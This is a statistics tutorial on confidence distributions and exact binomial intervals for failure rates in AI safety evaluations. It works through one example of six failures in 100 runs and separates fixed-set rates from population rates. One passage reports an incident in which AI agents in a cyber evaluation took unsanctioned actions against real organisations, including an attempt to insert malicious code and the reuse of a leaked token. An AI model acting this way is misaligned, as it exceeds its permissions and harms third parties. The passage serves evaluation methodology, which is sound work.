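# Confidence distributions for failure rates: coverage with small and correlated evaluation samples

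## What a confidence distribution says about a failure rate

A confidence distribution summarizes what data show about an unknown quantity. It spreads confidence over every value the quantity could take, so a reader can obtain a bound at any confidence level. A conventional report gives one estimate, perhaps with an interval at a single level such as 95%. Confidence distributions belong to frequentist statistics, which judges a method by how often it would be right in repeated use. They don't need a prior distribution, the starting set of beliefs that a Bayesian analysis requires. *Confidence Distributions and Related Themes* (Hjort and Schweder, 2017) compares the role of a confidence distribution to that of the posterior distribution in Bayesian work.

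The unknown quantity in an AI safety evaluation is often a failure rate. Evaluators give a system a set of items (prompts, questions or scenarios) and let it attempt each item one or more times. Each attempt is a run. A run fails if it ends in the behaviour the evaluators are testing for, such as compliance with a harmful request. The failure rate, p, is the probability that a run fails. Evaluators can't observe p directly, only the number of runs that fail.

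Suppose a developer has promised to release a system only if its failure rate is below 10%. The developer runs each of 20 evaluation items five times, and six of the 100 runs fail, four on one item and one each on two others. The observed failure rate is 6%, but a system with a true rate of 10% would also sometimes produce six failures in 100 runs. How confident can the developer be that the true rate is below 10%?

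A quick answer comes from the normal approximation. If the 100 runs are independent and share one failure rate, the estimate 0.06 has a standard error of √(0.06 × 0.94 / 100), or about 0.0237. That gives the function

C(p) = Φ((p − 0.06) / 0.0237),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At p = 0.10 it equals 0.954, so the evaluator would report about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. Whether anyone should believe that figure depends on what "confidence" promises and on whether the runs meet the conditions behind the formula.

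### Coverage at one true rate and coverage on average

A confidence bound is a limit that the evaluator calculates from the data and expects to lie on a particular side of the true rate. In safety work the upper bound usually matters most, as in "the failure rate is at most 9.9%, with 95% confidence". If the evaluator repeated the evaluation many times on the same system, following the same plan with fresh runs, and calculated a new bound each time, coverage would be the share of repetitions in which the bound was correct. An upper bound is correct when the true rate lies at or below it. The 95% is the nominal level, which is the coverage that the evaluator attributes to the method, and the actual coverage can differ from it.

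Coverage generally depends on the true rate, as the normal formula illustrates. Suppose the runs are independent and the true rate is exactly 10%. The formula's 95% upper bound falls below 10% whenever an evaluation has six or fewer failures, which happens in 11.7% of evaluations, so coverage is 88.3%. At a true rate of 1%, coverage drops to about 63%, because more than a third of evaluations have no failures and the formula then gives an upper bound of zero.

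Each of those figures is pointwise, meaning that it describes coverage at one true rate. One can also average coverage over many systems with different true rates, but the average can look good even when coverage is poor at some rates. Suppose a bound covers the truth 99% of the time for systems that fail in 2% of runs, but only 75% of the time for systems that fail in 12%. If five out of six systems have the lower rate, average coverage is 95%. A developer who checked only the average would see nothing wrong, even though the bound would be too low in a quarter of the evaluations of the worse systems. The average also changes with the mix of systems, which the developer rarely knows. For these reasons, the theory of confidence distributions requires correct coverage at every possible true rate.

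### The definition, and why its quantiles are valid bounds

Singh, Xie and Strawderman (2007), in *Confidence distribution (CD)*, give what is now the usual definition, essentially the one that Schweder and Hjort had published in 2002. For a failure rate, a function C(p, data) is a confidence distribution if it meets two conditions:

- For any given data, C(p, data) is a continuous cumulative distribution function in p, climbing from 0 to 1 as p increases.
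- At the true rate p₀, the value C(p₀, data) has a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 as the data vary from one evaluation to the next.

The first condition concerns only form, so any smooth curve with the right shape meets it. The second relates the curve to the true failure rate, p₀. Suppose a thousand teams evaluate the same system, each builds its own curve, and someone who knows p₀ reads the height of every curve at that point. About 50 of the heights should be below 0.05, about 500 below 0.5, and about 50 above 0.95. If too many are near 1, the curves place too much confidence on rates lower than the true one, which is the dangerous direction of error for a safety evaluation. If too many are near 0.5, the method is too cautious.

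To show that the bounds are valid, let u be the α-quantile of the confidence distribution, the value of p at which C(p, data) = α.

1. Since C rises with p, the true rate p₀ is at or below u exactly when C(p₀, data) ≤ α.
2. Hence Pr(p₀ ≤ u) = Pr(C(p₀, data) ≤ α).
3. C(p₀, data) is uniform, so the probability on the right equals α.

So the 0.95 quantile is a 95% upper bound, the 0.80 quantile is an 80% upper bound, and so on for every level. Conversely, if you have a valid upper bound at each level, and the bounds rise smoothly with the level, you can invert the family of bounds to obtain C. *Combining information from independent sources through confidence distributions* (Singh, Xie and Strawderman, 2005) starts from the equivalence in the first line.

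Singh and colleagues prove that a confidence bound for p also gives a bound, at the same confidence level, for any quantity that rises with p. For example, the chance of at least one failure in ten independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. If 9.9% is a 95% upper bound for p, then about 65% is a 95% upper bound for that chance.

Uniformity makes a confidence distribution's stated error rates correct, but it does not make the distribution precise. An evaluator who threw away 75 of the 100 runs could still build a valid confidence distribution from the other 25, but its intervals would be roughly twice as wide. Among valid distributions, Singh and colleagues prefer the one that tends to place less confidence far from the true value.

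### Reading the confidence curve

Two-sided intervals are easier to see on a different plot. The confidence curve is

cc(p) = |1 − 2C(p)|.

It touches zero at the median of the confidence distribution, where C is one half, and rises towards 1 on either side. To find the 90% interval, draw a horizontal line at height 0.90. The line crosses the curve at two points, where C equals 0.05 and 0.95, and the interval runs between them. A line at any other height gives the interval at that level. For the evaluation with six failures, the normal formula gives these values:

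| Level | Upper bound at that level | Two-sided interval at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0% | 4.4% to 7.6% |
| 80% | 8.0% | 3.0% to 9.0% |
| 90% | 9.0% | 2.1% to 9.9% |
| 95% | 9.9% | 1.3% to 10.7% |
| 99% | 11.5% | −0.1% to 12.1% |

The two columns are easy to confuse. The upper end of a 95% two-sided interval is a 97.5% upper bound, since the interval leaves 2.5% on each side. In this example the difference decides the question: the 95% upper bound is just under the developer's 10% line and the 95% interval stretches past it. A report that gives only "the 95% figure" without saying which one is close to useless here. (The negative rate in the bottom row is a symptom of the approximation.)

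Confidence curves for small probabilities are often lopsided. Hjort and Schweder study Usain Bolt's first 100-metre record, the 9.72 seconds he ran in 2008. From 195 races of 10.00 seconds or better, run between 2000 and 2007, they estimate the probability that someone would run 9.72 or faster during 2008. Their estimate is 0.034, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.189. A symmetric "estimate plus or minus" interval would misrepresent that uncertainty, and the same problem arises for failure rates near zero.

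The height of the confidence distribution C at a threshold is the confidence that the parameter is no higher than that threshold. In the same article, Hjort and Schweder combine six trials of the heart drug lidocaine to estimate the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it. The estimate is 1.732, and C(1) = 0.021. The confidence that the drug does not raise the death rate is therefore 0.021, which is also the p-value of the corresponding one-sided test. For the developer's question, C(0.10) = 0.954 is the confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, and the p-value against the hypothesis that it is 10% or more is 0.046.

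### Why 0.95 is not the probability that the rate is below the bound

A confidence distribution is calibrated if its stated confidence equals its coverage at every level, whatever the true rate. In weather forecasting, calibration means that it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, so forecasters check it by grouping days by the announced probability. Coverage is instead calculated over all the evaluations one might run on a system, including those that would have produced two failures or eleven.

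Suppose every system a laboratory tests has a failure rate of either 4% or 12%, and runs are independent. Every evaluation with exactly six failures in 100 runs gives the same 95% upper bound of 9.9%, which is correct for the 4% systems and too low for the 12% systems. If nine in ten of the systems tested have the lower rate, about 98% of the bounds from these six-failure evaluations are correct. If nine in ten have the higher rate, only about 35% are. The data and the stated confidence are the same in both cases, but the share of correct bounds depends on the mix of systems, and C contains no information about that mix.

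The developer can use a confidence distribution to limit how often a system with too high a failure rate passes evaluation. Suppose a system is released only if the confidence that p is below 10% reaches 0.95. If the confidence distribution is exact, a system whose true rate is 10% or more would pass in at most 5% of evaluations. This limit applies to each such system, regardless of how many exist, but it does not mean that 95% of the systems that pass have rates below 10%.

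Reading C as an ordinary probability distribution causes further trouble for claims other than one-sided bounds. Hjort and Schweder note that only some standard probability calculations turn one confidence distribution into another, and in bad cases a false claim can regularly receive high confidence.

### From Fisher's fiducial distribution to the modern version

The idea of a confidence distribution is older than the term. Fisher (1930), in *Inverse Probability*, wanted to make probability statements about a parameter without a Bayesian prior, which he regarded as arbitrary. He pointed out that assuming all values of a parameter are equally likely generally contradicts the same assumption about a function of it. His example was a correlation estimated from four pairs of observations. If the sample correlation is 0.99, he reasoned, the true correlation can be below about 0.765 only if the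 sample value has exceeded its 95% point, which happens in one trial in 20. Repeating the argument for every percentage gives what he called the fiducial distribution.

Fisher wrote that if one drew populations at random and kept only the samples with a correlation of exactly 0.99, the share with a true correlation below 0.765 might be 10%, and that this would not contradict the 5%. He also limited the argument to continuous measurements. A count of failures can only be a whole number, which rules out exact uniformity. For counts, statisticians can use weaker definitions, such as the upper and lower confidence distributions in *Leveraging the Fisher randomization test using confidence distributions* (2020), which require only an inequality.

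Jerzy Neyman built the theory of confidence intervals in the same decade. He kept the long-run frequencies but refused to attach a probability distribution to a fixed unknown number. The phrase "confidence distribution" seems to come from David Cox's *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (1958). Decades later, Cox described the construction as a collection of statements, one at each level, each true in the stated proportion of a hypothetical long run. The essay *Can't Take the Fiducial Out of Fisher* (2018) reproduces the passage. Cox rejected Fisher's stronger reading. The handbook chapter *Distributions for Parameters* quotes him in 2016 calling the fiducial approach "almost certainly a major error".

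Singh and colleagues think that reputation held the subject back, along with a lack of interest in practical uses. They quote Bradley Efron's guess in 1998 that Fisher's biggest blunder might yet become "a big hit in the 21st century". Schweder and Hjort (2002) and, independently, Singh, Xie and Strawderman revived the subject by treating C as an estimator. A point estimate uses one number to estimate p and an interval uses two, whereas a confidence distribution uses a whole function. Singh and Xie (2012) defend this account, in which C is not a distribution of the fixed parameter. The review *Bridging Bayesian, frequentist and fiducial (BFF) inferences using confidence distribution* (2020) likens the coverage condition to unbiasedness, since both are performance standards that an estimator either meets or fails.

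The Bayesian statistician Christian Robert, in *Comments on "Confidence distribution, the frequentist distribution estimator of a parameter"* (2012), objects to multiplying a confidence distribution by a prior as if both were densities of the same random variable. Hjort and Schweder also report his complaint that a confidence distribution is only a nested family of confidence regions in another form. That seems right, but it does little harm for a failure rate, because a reader who wants bounds at several levels needs such a family. Hjort and Schweder go further than Singh and Xie and treat the distribution as an "epistemic" probability, a measure of what one may reasonably believe. The narrower reading is safer for a release decision because the definition guarantees only coverage.

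### What the 95% takes for granted

Cox qualified his claim about a long run of true statements with "assuming the model is sound". For the 95.4% figure, this means making three assumptions.

The approximation works only if the evaluation contains enough data. The normal formula places about 0.6% of its confidence on failure rates below zero, which is a mild warning. If the same evaluation had produced no failures, the standard error would be zero and the formula would fail completely, putting all its confidence on a failure rate of exactly 0% after only 100 runs.

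The outcomes must also be independent, so that each run adds as much information as the one before. The pattern of failures makes independence unlikely. If all 100 runs were independent with a failure rate of 6%, only about one evaluation in 800 would include an item that failed at least four of its five runs. A fifth run on an item that has already failed three or four times adds little information about the other items.

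Finally, every run must come from one common distribution. Singh and colleagues state their definition for independent draws from a single population, and the standard error formula makes the same assumption. Evaluations violate it when items differ in difficulty, when testers revise their prompts after seeing early results, or when the developer updates the system halfway through. The item with four failures may simply have a failure rate near 80%. Such differences between items appear as correlation among runs on the same item if the 20 items are a random draw from a larger pool, and as unequal rates if they are the only items of interest.

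## Which failure rate is estimated: the test items or the population behind them

The developer wants to know whether the system's failure rate is below 10%, but an evaluation with 20 items can be used to estimate two different rates. The fixed-set rate is the average failure rate over those 20 items alone. The population rate is the average over the wider population the items come from, such as all harmful requests of a certain type that users might send. The observed 6% can estimate either rate, but its uncertainty depends on which one the developer means.

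Coverage depends on what changes from one repetition of the evaluation to the next. For the fixed-set rate, evaluators would rerun the same 20 items, and only the system's responses would vary. For the population rate, they would draw 20 new items each time, and some draws would contain more troublesome items than others. In the example, the normal formula gave a 95% upper bound of 9.9%. With the standard errors worked out below, bounds calculated this way cover the fixed-set rate in roughly 99% of repetitions and the population rate in roughly 83%. Evaluators can check whether the 95% is right only after the developer has chosen a target.

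### The variance of the observed rate

Suppose an evaluation has K items with m runs each. Item i has its own failure rate pᵢ, and runs on the same item are independent given pᵢ. The variance of the observed rate p̂ then follows in three steps.

1. A single run on item i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Let W be the average of these within-item variances. For a given set of items, the observed rate averages Km independent runs, so its variance is W/(Km).
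2. The expected value of p̂ for those items is the average of their rates, which is the fixed-set rate. If the items are independent draws from a population whose item rates have variance B, this average changes from draw to draw, with variance B/K.
3. The law of total variance adds the two parts: Var(p̂) = B/K + W/(Km), where W is now the average over the population.

The calculation for the population rate includes both terms. For the fixed-set rate, it stops at step 1 because every repetition uses the same items, so the spread between them adds no sampling error.

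*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition and gives estimators that need only the observed failure share of each item. Each item contributes its share times one minus that share, and the estimate of W is the average contribution multiplied by m/(m − 1). In the running example, the item with four failures contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the two items with one failure contribute 0.16 each, and the other 17 contribute nothing. The average is 0.024, and multiplying by 5/4 gives W = 0.03. The standard error for the fixed-set rate is therefore √(0.03/100), or 0.0173.

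The evaluators can calculate the standard error of the population rate directly from the 20 observed shares, whose sample variance is 0.0341. Of that variance, 0.03/5 = 0.006 is noise from having only five runs per item, which leaves B ≈ 0.0281. The standard error of the population rate should include this noise, so it is √(0.0341/20), or 0.0413.

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% upper bound | Confidence that the rate is below 10% |
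|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-set rate | 1.7 points | 8.8% | 0.990 |
| All 100 runs pooled as if independent with one rate | 2.4 points | 9.9% | 0.954 |
| Population rate | 4.1 points | 12.8% | 0.834 |

If the developer requires 0.95 confidence for release, the system passes when the failure rate is estimated for the fixed test set and fails when it is estimated for the population. The pooled formula from the previous section gives a variance between the correct values for these two rates, so it is wrong for both. Its variance is p(1 − p)/(Km), which equals (W + B)/(Km), so it divides B by the total number of runs. The population rate requires dividing B by the number of items, and the fixed-set rate requires leaving B out.

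All these figures still rely on the normal approximation, and the population row also depends heavily on one item. Without the item that failed four times, the observed rate would drop from 6% to 2.1% and the population standard error from 4.1 points to 1.4. If one in 20 items in the population is that bad, a random draw of 20 would include none of them about 36% of the time, and the evaluators would then report a low rate with a small standard error.

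### Runs that are independent on each item and correlated when pooled

The same 100 runs count as independent for one target and correlated for the other. Suppose the true item rates equal the observed ones, so that one item fails 80% of the time, two each fail 20% of the time, and 17 never fail. Once the evaluators have picked an item, the result of one run doesn't change the chance of failure on the next.

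Suppose someone picks an item at random without telling the evaluators which one it is. The first run fails with probability 6%. If it fails, the item is probably the one with the 80% rate, and the chance that the next run also fails rises to 60%. The chance rises because the first failure is evidence about which item was picked, not because it affects the next run.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on repeated security checks, gives the resulting correlation as the variance of the item rates divided by q(1 − q), where q is their mean. With the estimates above, the correlation in the running example is about 0.0281/0.0581, or 0.48. This correlation appears only if the choice of items is treated as random. The next section covers the design effect, which converts such a correlation into a loss of information.

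Runs on the same item can also depend on each other. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, models repeated responses to one prompt as independent trials, but warns that shared model state, temporary serving problems or rate limits could correlate them. Uncertainty estimates that assume independence would then be too optimistic. This mostly affects the fixed-set standard error, which depends entirely on the variation between runs on the same item. The population standard error is based on differences between whole items, so it remains valid when runs within an item are dependent, as long as the items are independent of each other. A serving fault that affected the whole evaluation would make both standard errors unreliable.

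### How large the error is in practice

Zhou and colleagues measured the error on a coding benchmark. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode under two prompts, with five runs for each combination, the same number of runs per item as in the running example. The site's automatic judge scored all 15,840 runs. The summary figures exclude two models with inconsistent settings.

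For the median model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for the population rate and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed-set rate. In the running example, these factors are about 1.7 and 1.4. Both factors were larger on the coding benchmark because runs on the same problem were highly correlated, with a median correlation of 0.74. The models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. When Zhou and colleagues used intervals that allowed for the choice of problems, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard at the 95% level.

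They also calculated how much repetition can improve precision. More runs per item reduce W/(Km) but not B/K, so the variance of the population estimate can fall by a factor of at most 1 + W/B compared with one run per item. The median value of this factor was 1.34, which means that unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. In the running example the factor is about 2.1, but five runs per item have already achieved most of that reduction. Unlimited further runs on the same 20 items would reduce the population standard error from 4.1 points to 3.7, while adding 20 new items with five runs each would reduce it to about 2.9. The fixed-set standard error, by contrast, approaches zero as the number of runs grows.

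New items often cost more than new runs. Zhou and colleagues show that, for a fixed budget, the best number of runs per item is √((W/B) × (cost per item / cost per run)). In the running example, five runs per item would be about right if writing and checking an item cost 23 times as much as a run. Repeated runs also let evaluators estimate W and B separately, which they need to do to calculate a standard error for the fixed-set rate. With only one run per item, they can still calculate the population standard error. Two or three runs per item are enough to separate W and B on this benchmark.

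These measurements come from one benchmark at a low sampling temperature, which makes a model's outputs less random. Higher temperatures would probably increase W. The sizes of the errors therefore don't transfer directly to a safety evaluation in which failures are rare, but both errors would have the same direction there, because the direction follows from the algebra.

### Intervals for a fixed set of items

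Zhou and colleagues estimated the fixed-set variance from the data, which is difficult when an evaluation has few failures. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, constructs intervals for a fixed set that don't need a large sample to be valid. The model treats the item rates as unknown constants and the result for each item as an independent binomial count. The target is the average over the items of any bounded function of the item's rate. It could be the rate itself, or a function that equals 1 when the rate is at least 50% and 0 otherwise, which gives the share of items that fail at least half the time. (Ye's examples count successes, but the mathematics is the same for failures.)

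If half the items in a 20-item benchmark always fail and the other half never do, every evaluation of that fixed set gives a failure rate of exactly 50%, with no sampling error. Treating the items as random draws from a population gives a standard error of 11 percentage points. That is correct for the population's failure rate, since another draw of 20 items might contain 12 that always fail instead of 10, but it is far too large for the fixed set's rate.

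Ye proves a general version of this point. The variance under random drawing equals the fixed-set variance plus a between-item term, which can't be negative. Several standard bounds for newly drawn items therefore keep at least their nominal coverage for the fixed set, but are wider than necessary. The proof relies partly on inequalities by Wassily Hoeffding from 1956 and 1963 that allow each observation to have its own probability. Ye has no such proof for some other well-known methods, and assuming more variance does not by itself guarantee that they are valid.

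To get narrower intervals, Ye tests every possible distribution of item rates against the data. For each candidate, the test compares the predicted and observed shares of items with at least one success, at least two, and so on. The permitted gap depends on the variance the candidate implies when the items stay fixed. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest value of the target among the candidates that pass. Its coverage is at least the nominal level for any number of items, any number of runs and any set of item rates. The guarantee also holds for all targets at once, including those the evaluators choose after seeing the results.

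Ye's test is conservative, and the intervals it gives are wide. In simulations with 100,000 data sets per setting, the test rejected the true distribution at most 0.2% of the time, though its nominal level allowed 5%. With 30 items, intervals for one of the targets were 0.32 to 0.39 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. For a developer with 20 items and five runs of each, such an interval is unlikely to show whether the failure rate is above or below 10%.

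Ye also tested a plug-in bootstrap in the simulations and describes it as the default in practice. It applies the target function to each item's observed success share, averages the results, and resamples the items with replacement to produce an interval. Its coverage was clearly below 95% in 41 of 135 simulation settings. Milder undercoverage would have gone unnoticed because each setting had only 15 to 30 repetitions. Even with 30, the interval had to miss at least five times before Ye counted the setting as clearly below 95%.

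This result is not evidence against bootstrapping an ordinary average failure rate. The 135 settings concerned a function that rises steeply from zero and then levels off, used as a smooth approximation to the share of items with any chance of success. An item with a success rate of 0.5% will usually show no success in 32 runs, so the plug-in method scores it as zero. Resampling the items repeats this bias. The plain average avoids it because each item's observed failure rate is an unbiased estimate of its true rate.

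### Counting actions, runs or items

Evaluators must decide what they are counting before they choose between a fixed set and a population. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, faced an awkward case in the summer of 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on two simulated networks. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project.

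Anthropic's model Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in the same run. The same incident therefore produces quite different rates:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per run, all models | 19/122 | 0.16 |
| Share of runs with at least one action, all models | 10/122 | 8.2% |
| Share of runs with at least one action, Mythos 5 | 9/43 | 21% |
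| Share of runs with at least one action, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1/35 | 2.9% |
| Share of runs with at least one action, the other five models | 0/44 | 0% |

The actions can't be treated as independent failures because AISI describes them as clustered into a few connected behaviours, mostly from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. Dividing 19 by 122 gives the average number of actions per run, not a probability, and a single run with many actions could change it a lot. The 8.2% is a probability of sorts, but it doesn't apply to any particular system, and it would have been higher if AISI had given more of the 122 runs to Mythos 5.

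Even the rates for individual models don't fit the binomial formula. The runs were not independent, even on the same network, because some changed the conditions for others. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. If each network counts as one item, the evaluation has only two items and can hardly support an interval for how often these agents would misbehave across cyber challenges in general.

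The running example has a similar ambiguity on a smaller scale. 6% of the runs failed, but three of the 20 items, or 15%, failed at least once. The average rate alone does not determine the share of items with a failure, which also depends on the number of runs. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* compares two populations that both have a mean rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.1 between runs. After five runs per item, 35% of items in one population and 34% in the other would have produced the outcome at least once. As the number of runs grows, the shares would approach 100% and 53%.

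### Choosing the target for a safety decision

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) argues for estimating the population rate. It treats the test questions as draws from an unseen "question universe" and aims to estimate the average score across that universe, so the conclusions should also hold for a new test with questions of similar difficulty. The population rate suits most release decisions because users will rarely send the exact prompts in the evaluation, and knowing the failure rate on those prompts alone does little to protect them. The developer in the example should therefore report 83% confidence that the population rate is below 10%, and should not release the system under the 0.95 rule.

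Few evaluators draw their items at random from a defined population. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems available, and admit that this is a census of one time window, which makes the population reading "an idealisation". Safety evaluators often write items by hand or keep the ones that an earlier model failed. A population interval then describes a hypothetical collection of similar items. That collection may differ from what users send, and a larger standard error doesn't correct for the difference.

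Items can also share a source, such as a template or an original question. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examines intervals for the score on a wider pool of problems. Even after a correction for correlation within a source, nominal 95% intervals for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts had coverage of only 85% with 20 sources of five problems each, and 76% with ten sources of ten problems each. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new sources should check the number of sources first, then the number of items.

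Sometimes the population is a small, finite bank of items. If the 20 items are a random sample from a bank of 40 and the developer cares only about that bank, the between-item term is halved and the standard error is about 3.2 points. If the evaluators run all 40 items, the between-item term is zero because the bank is then a fixed set.

Ye recommends the fixed-set rate for reporting performance on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing a closed collection. In safety work, a developer might have a list of requests that the system must refuse, or might want to check whether a patch reduced failures on the items that prompted it. For those questions, the fixed-set interval is more precise and requires no assumption about where the items came from. Broadwater makes a related case for running the same prompts many times. A model that refuses a request once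 may comply on a later attempt, and one response per prompt isn't enough to distinguish it from a model that refuses reliably. However, extra runs give no information about prompts outside the set.

Neither average is enough if an attacker can choose the prompt. The item with four failures in five runs contributes only four percentage points to the overall 6%. If its true failure rate is 80%, an attacker who finds it and tries twice has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer worried about such an attacker needs a bound on the worst item's failure rate, and five runs per item provide only a rough one.

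## Exact confidence distributions from a count of failures

The developer's confidence figures so far all rely on a normal approximation, and six failures are few for that purpose. Suppose for now that all n = 100 runs are independent and have the same failure rate p. The number of failures, Y, then has a binomial distribution:

P(Y = k | p) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Evaluators can calculate bounds directly from this formula. The four failures on one item make independence doubtful, but assuming independence lets evaluators separate the error caused by small counts from the error caused by correlation.

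### One count, two distributions

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard exact method in 1934. The method finds an upper bound by raising p until a count as low as the observed one becomes improbable. At p = 11.5%, six or fewer failures occur in 5% of evaluations, so 11.5% is the 95% upper bound. The method finds a lower bound by reducing p until a count as high as the observed one becomes improbable. At p = 2.6%, six or more failures occur in 5% of evaluations, so 2.6% is the 95% lower bound.

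Repeating this at every level for an observed count y gives two functions:

- C_upper(p) = P(Y > y | p), whose quantiles are the upper bounds.
- C_lower(p) = P(Y ≥ y | p), whose quantiles are the lower bounds.

Both are Beta distributions, a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1. We can see why by imagining that each run draws a random number uniformly between 0 and 1 and fails if the number is at most p.

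1. At least k runs fail exactly when the k-th smallest of the n numbers is at most p.
2. The k-th smallest of n uniform numbers has a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution.
3. P(Y ≥ k | p) is therefore the cumulative distribution function of Beta(k, n − k + 1) at p.

Setting k = y gives Beta(y, n − y + 1) for C_lower, and setting k = y + 1 gives Beta(y + 1, n − y) for C_upper. With six failures in 100 runs, these are Beta(6, 95) and Beta(7, 94). The 2.5% quantile of the first and the 97.5% quantile of the second are the endpoints of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, 2.2% to 12.6%.

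The two functions differ by P(Y = y | p), the probability of exactly the observed count. At p = 10%, C_lower is 0.942 and C_upper is 0.883, and the gap of 0.060 is the probability of exactly six failures. For a continuous measurement, any single value has probability zero, so the two functions are the same confidence distribution. For a count, the evaluator must decide how much of the observed outcome's probability to include. The upper bounds use C_upper, the more cautious choice, so the confidence that the rate is below 10% is 0.883.

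The upper bounds have at least their nominal coverage at every true rate. A 95% upper bound falls below the true rate only if the count is in a lower tail whose total probability at that rate is less than 5%, so this happens less than 5% of the time. The same argument works for the lower bounds with the upper tail.

### Why no fixed rule has exact coverage

An evaluation with n runs has only n + 1 possible failure counts, so a method that uses only the count has only n + 1 possible upper bounds. The coverage at a true rate p is the total probability of the counts whose bounds are at or above p. Between two neighbouring bounds, the set of those counts stays the same and coverage rises smoothly with p. Once p passes a bound, the count for that bound leaves the set, and coverage falls by that count's probability.

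The Clopper-Pearson bound for six failures is 11.5%. Coverage is 97.8% when the true rate is just below 11.5%, but drops to 95.0% when the rate is just above it, because six failures then no longer give a correct bound. Choosing different bounds moves these drops but can't remove them, so coverage can't equal 95% at every rate. The intervals are called "exact" because they use the binomial distribution. *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* (Agresti and Min, 2001) points out that their coverage is only guaranteed to be no lower than the nominal level.

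A random number would fix the coverage. Agresti (2007), in *Reducing Conservatism of Exact Small-Sample Inference for Discrete Data*, describes a proposal that W. L. Stevens made in 1950. The evaluator draws V uniformly between 0 and 1 and uses

C(p) = P(Y > y | p) + V × P(Y = y | p).

At the true rate this has an exactly uniform distribution, so it meets the coverage condition for a confidence distribution. But two evaluators with identical data would report different bounds. For six failures, the 95% upper bound could be anywhere from 10.2% to 11.5%, depending on V. Stevens expected most people to find the idea "repugnant", and a developer could cheat by redrawing V until the system passed. Charles Geyer and Glen Meeden later suggested "fuzzy" intervals, which show the result for all values of V at once. These avoid the arbitrary draw, but they don't give the single number that a release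 rule needs.

### The mid-p distribution

A simpler compromise replaces V by its average, one half:

C_mid(p) = P(Y > y | p) + ½ P(Y = y | p).

This half-corrected function is the mid-p confidence distribution. It is the average of C_upper and C_lower and depends only on the data. At the true rate, its expected value is exactly one half, the mean of a uniform distribution on [0, 1]. This is because Y and the count Y′ from an independent repetition of the evaluation are equally likely to be the larger, so the chance that Y′ exceeds Y plus half the chance of a tie is one half.

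For the developer, C_mid(0.10) = 0.913, halfway between 0.883 and 0.942. The 95% upper bound is 11.0%, and the 95% two-sided interval runs from 2.5% to 12.1%.

Evaluators obtain these limits by averaging the two distributions and then finding the quantile. Averaging the two quantiles gives a different answer. One formula in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) mistakenly averages the quantiles, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) corrects it. In the running example, the mistaken formula would give an upper limit of 11.9% instead of 12.1%.

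The mid-p upper bound does not guarantee 95% coverage. For six failures, coverage drops from 96.9% to 93.1% as the true rate passes the bound, a drop centred on 95%. The drop can be larger at other counts, but coverage never falls below 90%. This is because the bound is below the true rate only for counts y where P(Y ≤ y) − ½P(Y = y) is below 5%. Since P(Y = y) can't exceed P(Y ≤ y), P(Y ≤ y) must then be below 10%.

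*Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, by Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly, proves a stronger property. At every true rate, mid-p has coverage at least as close to the nominal level as any other one-sided method that uses no random number and whose upper bound never falls as failures increase. For a true rate p, the coverage of such a method depends only on the lowest failure count whose bound covers p. Mid-p sets that count so that the probability of observing at least that many failures is as near as possible to 95%.

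### Wilson and Jeffreys

Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 keeps the normal approximation but changes the standard error. The usual formula takes the standard error at the observed rate. Wilson takes it at each candidate rate p, which gives the confidence distribution

C_W(p) = Φ((p − p̂) / √(p(1 − p)/n)).

To assess a rate of 10%, the developer needs to know how often a system with that rate would have so few failures. Failure counts vary more at 10% than at 6%, so using the 10% rate raises the standard error from 0.0237 to 0.03 and lowers the confidence from 0.954 to Φ(1.33) = 0.909. This change alone removes most of the difference between the normal formula and the exact methods.

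Solving for the two-sided limits gives a quadratic equation, with solutions

(y + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n)),

where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The centre is the observed rate after adding about two failures and two successes. For the running example it is 7.6%, and the interval extends 4.8 points on either side. No confidence falls below zero, unlike with the usual formula.

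The Jeffreys interval uses the quantiles of Beta(y + ½, n − y + ½), a Bayesian posterior distribution. This distribution's parameters are midway between those of C_lower and C_upper, so it closely resembles the mid-p distribution.

| Method | 95% interval | 95% upper bound | Confidence that the rate is below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.3% to 10.7% | 9.9% | 0.954 |
| Jeffreys | 2.5% to 11.9% | 10.9% | 0.916 |
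| Mid-p | 2.5% to 12.1% | 11.0% | 0.913 |
| Wilson | 2.8% to 12.5% | 11.2% | 0.909 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 2.2% to 12.6% | 11.5% | 0.883 |

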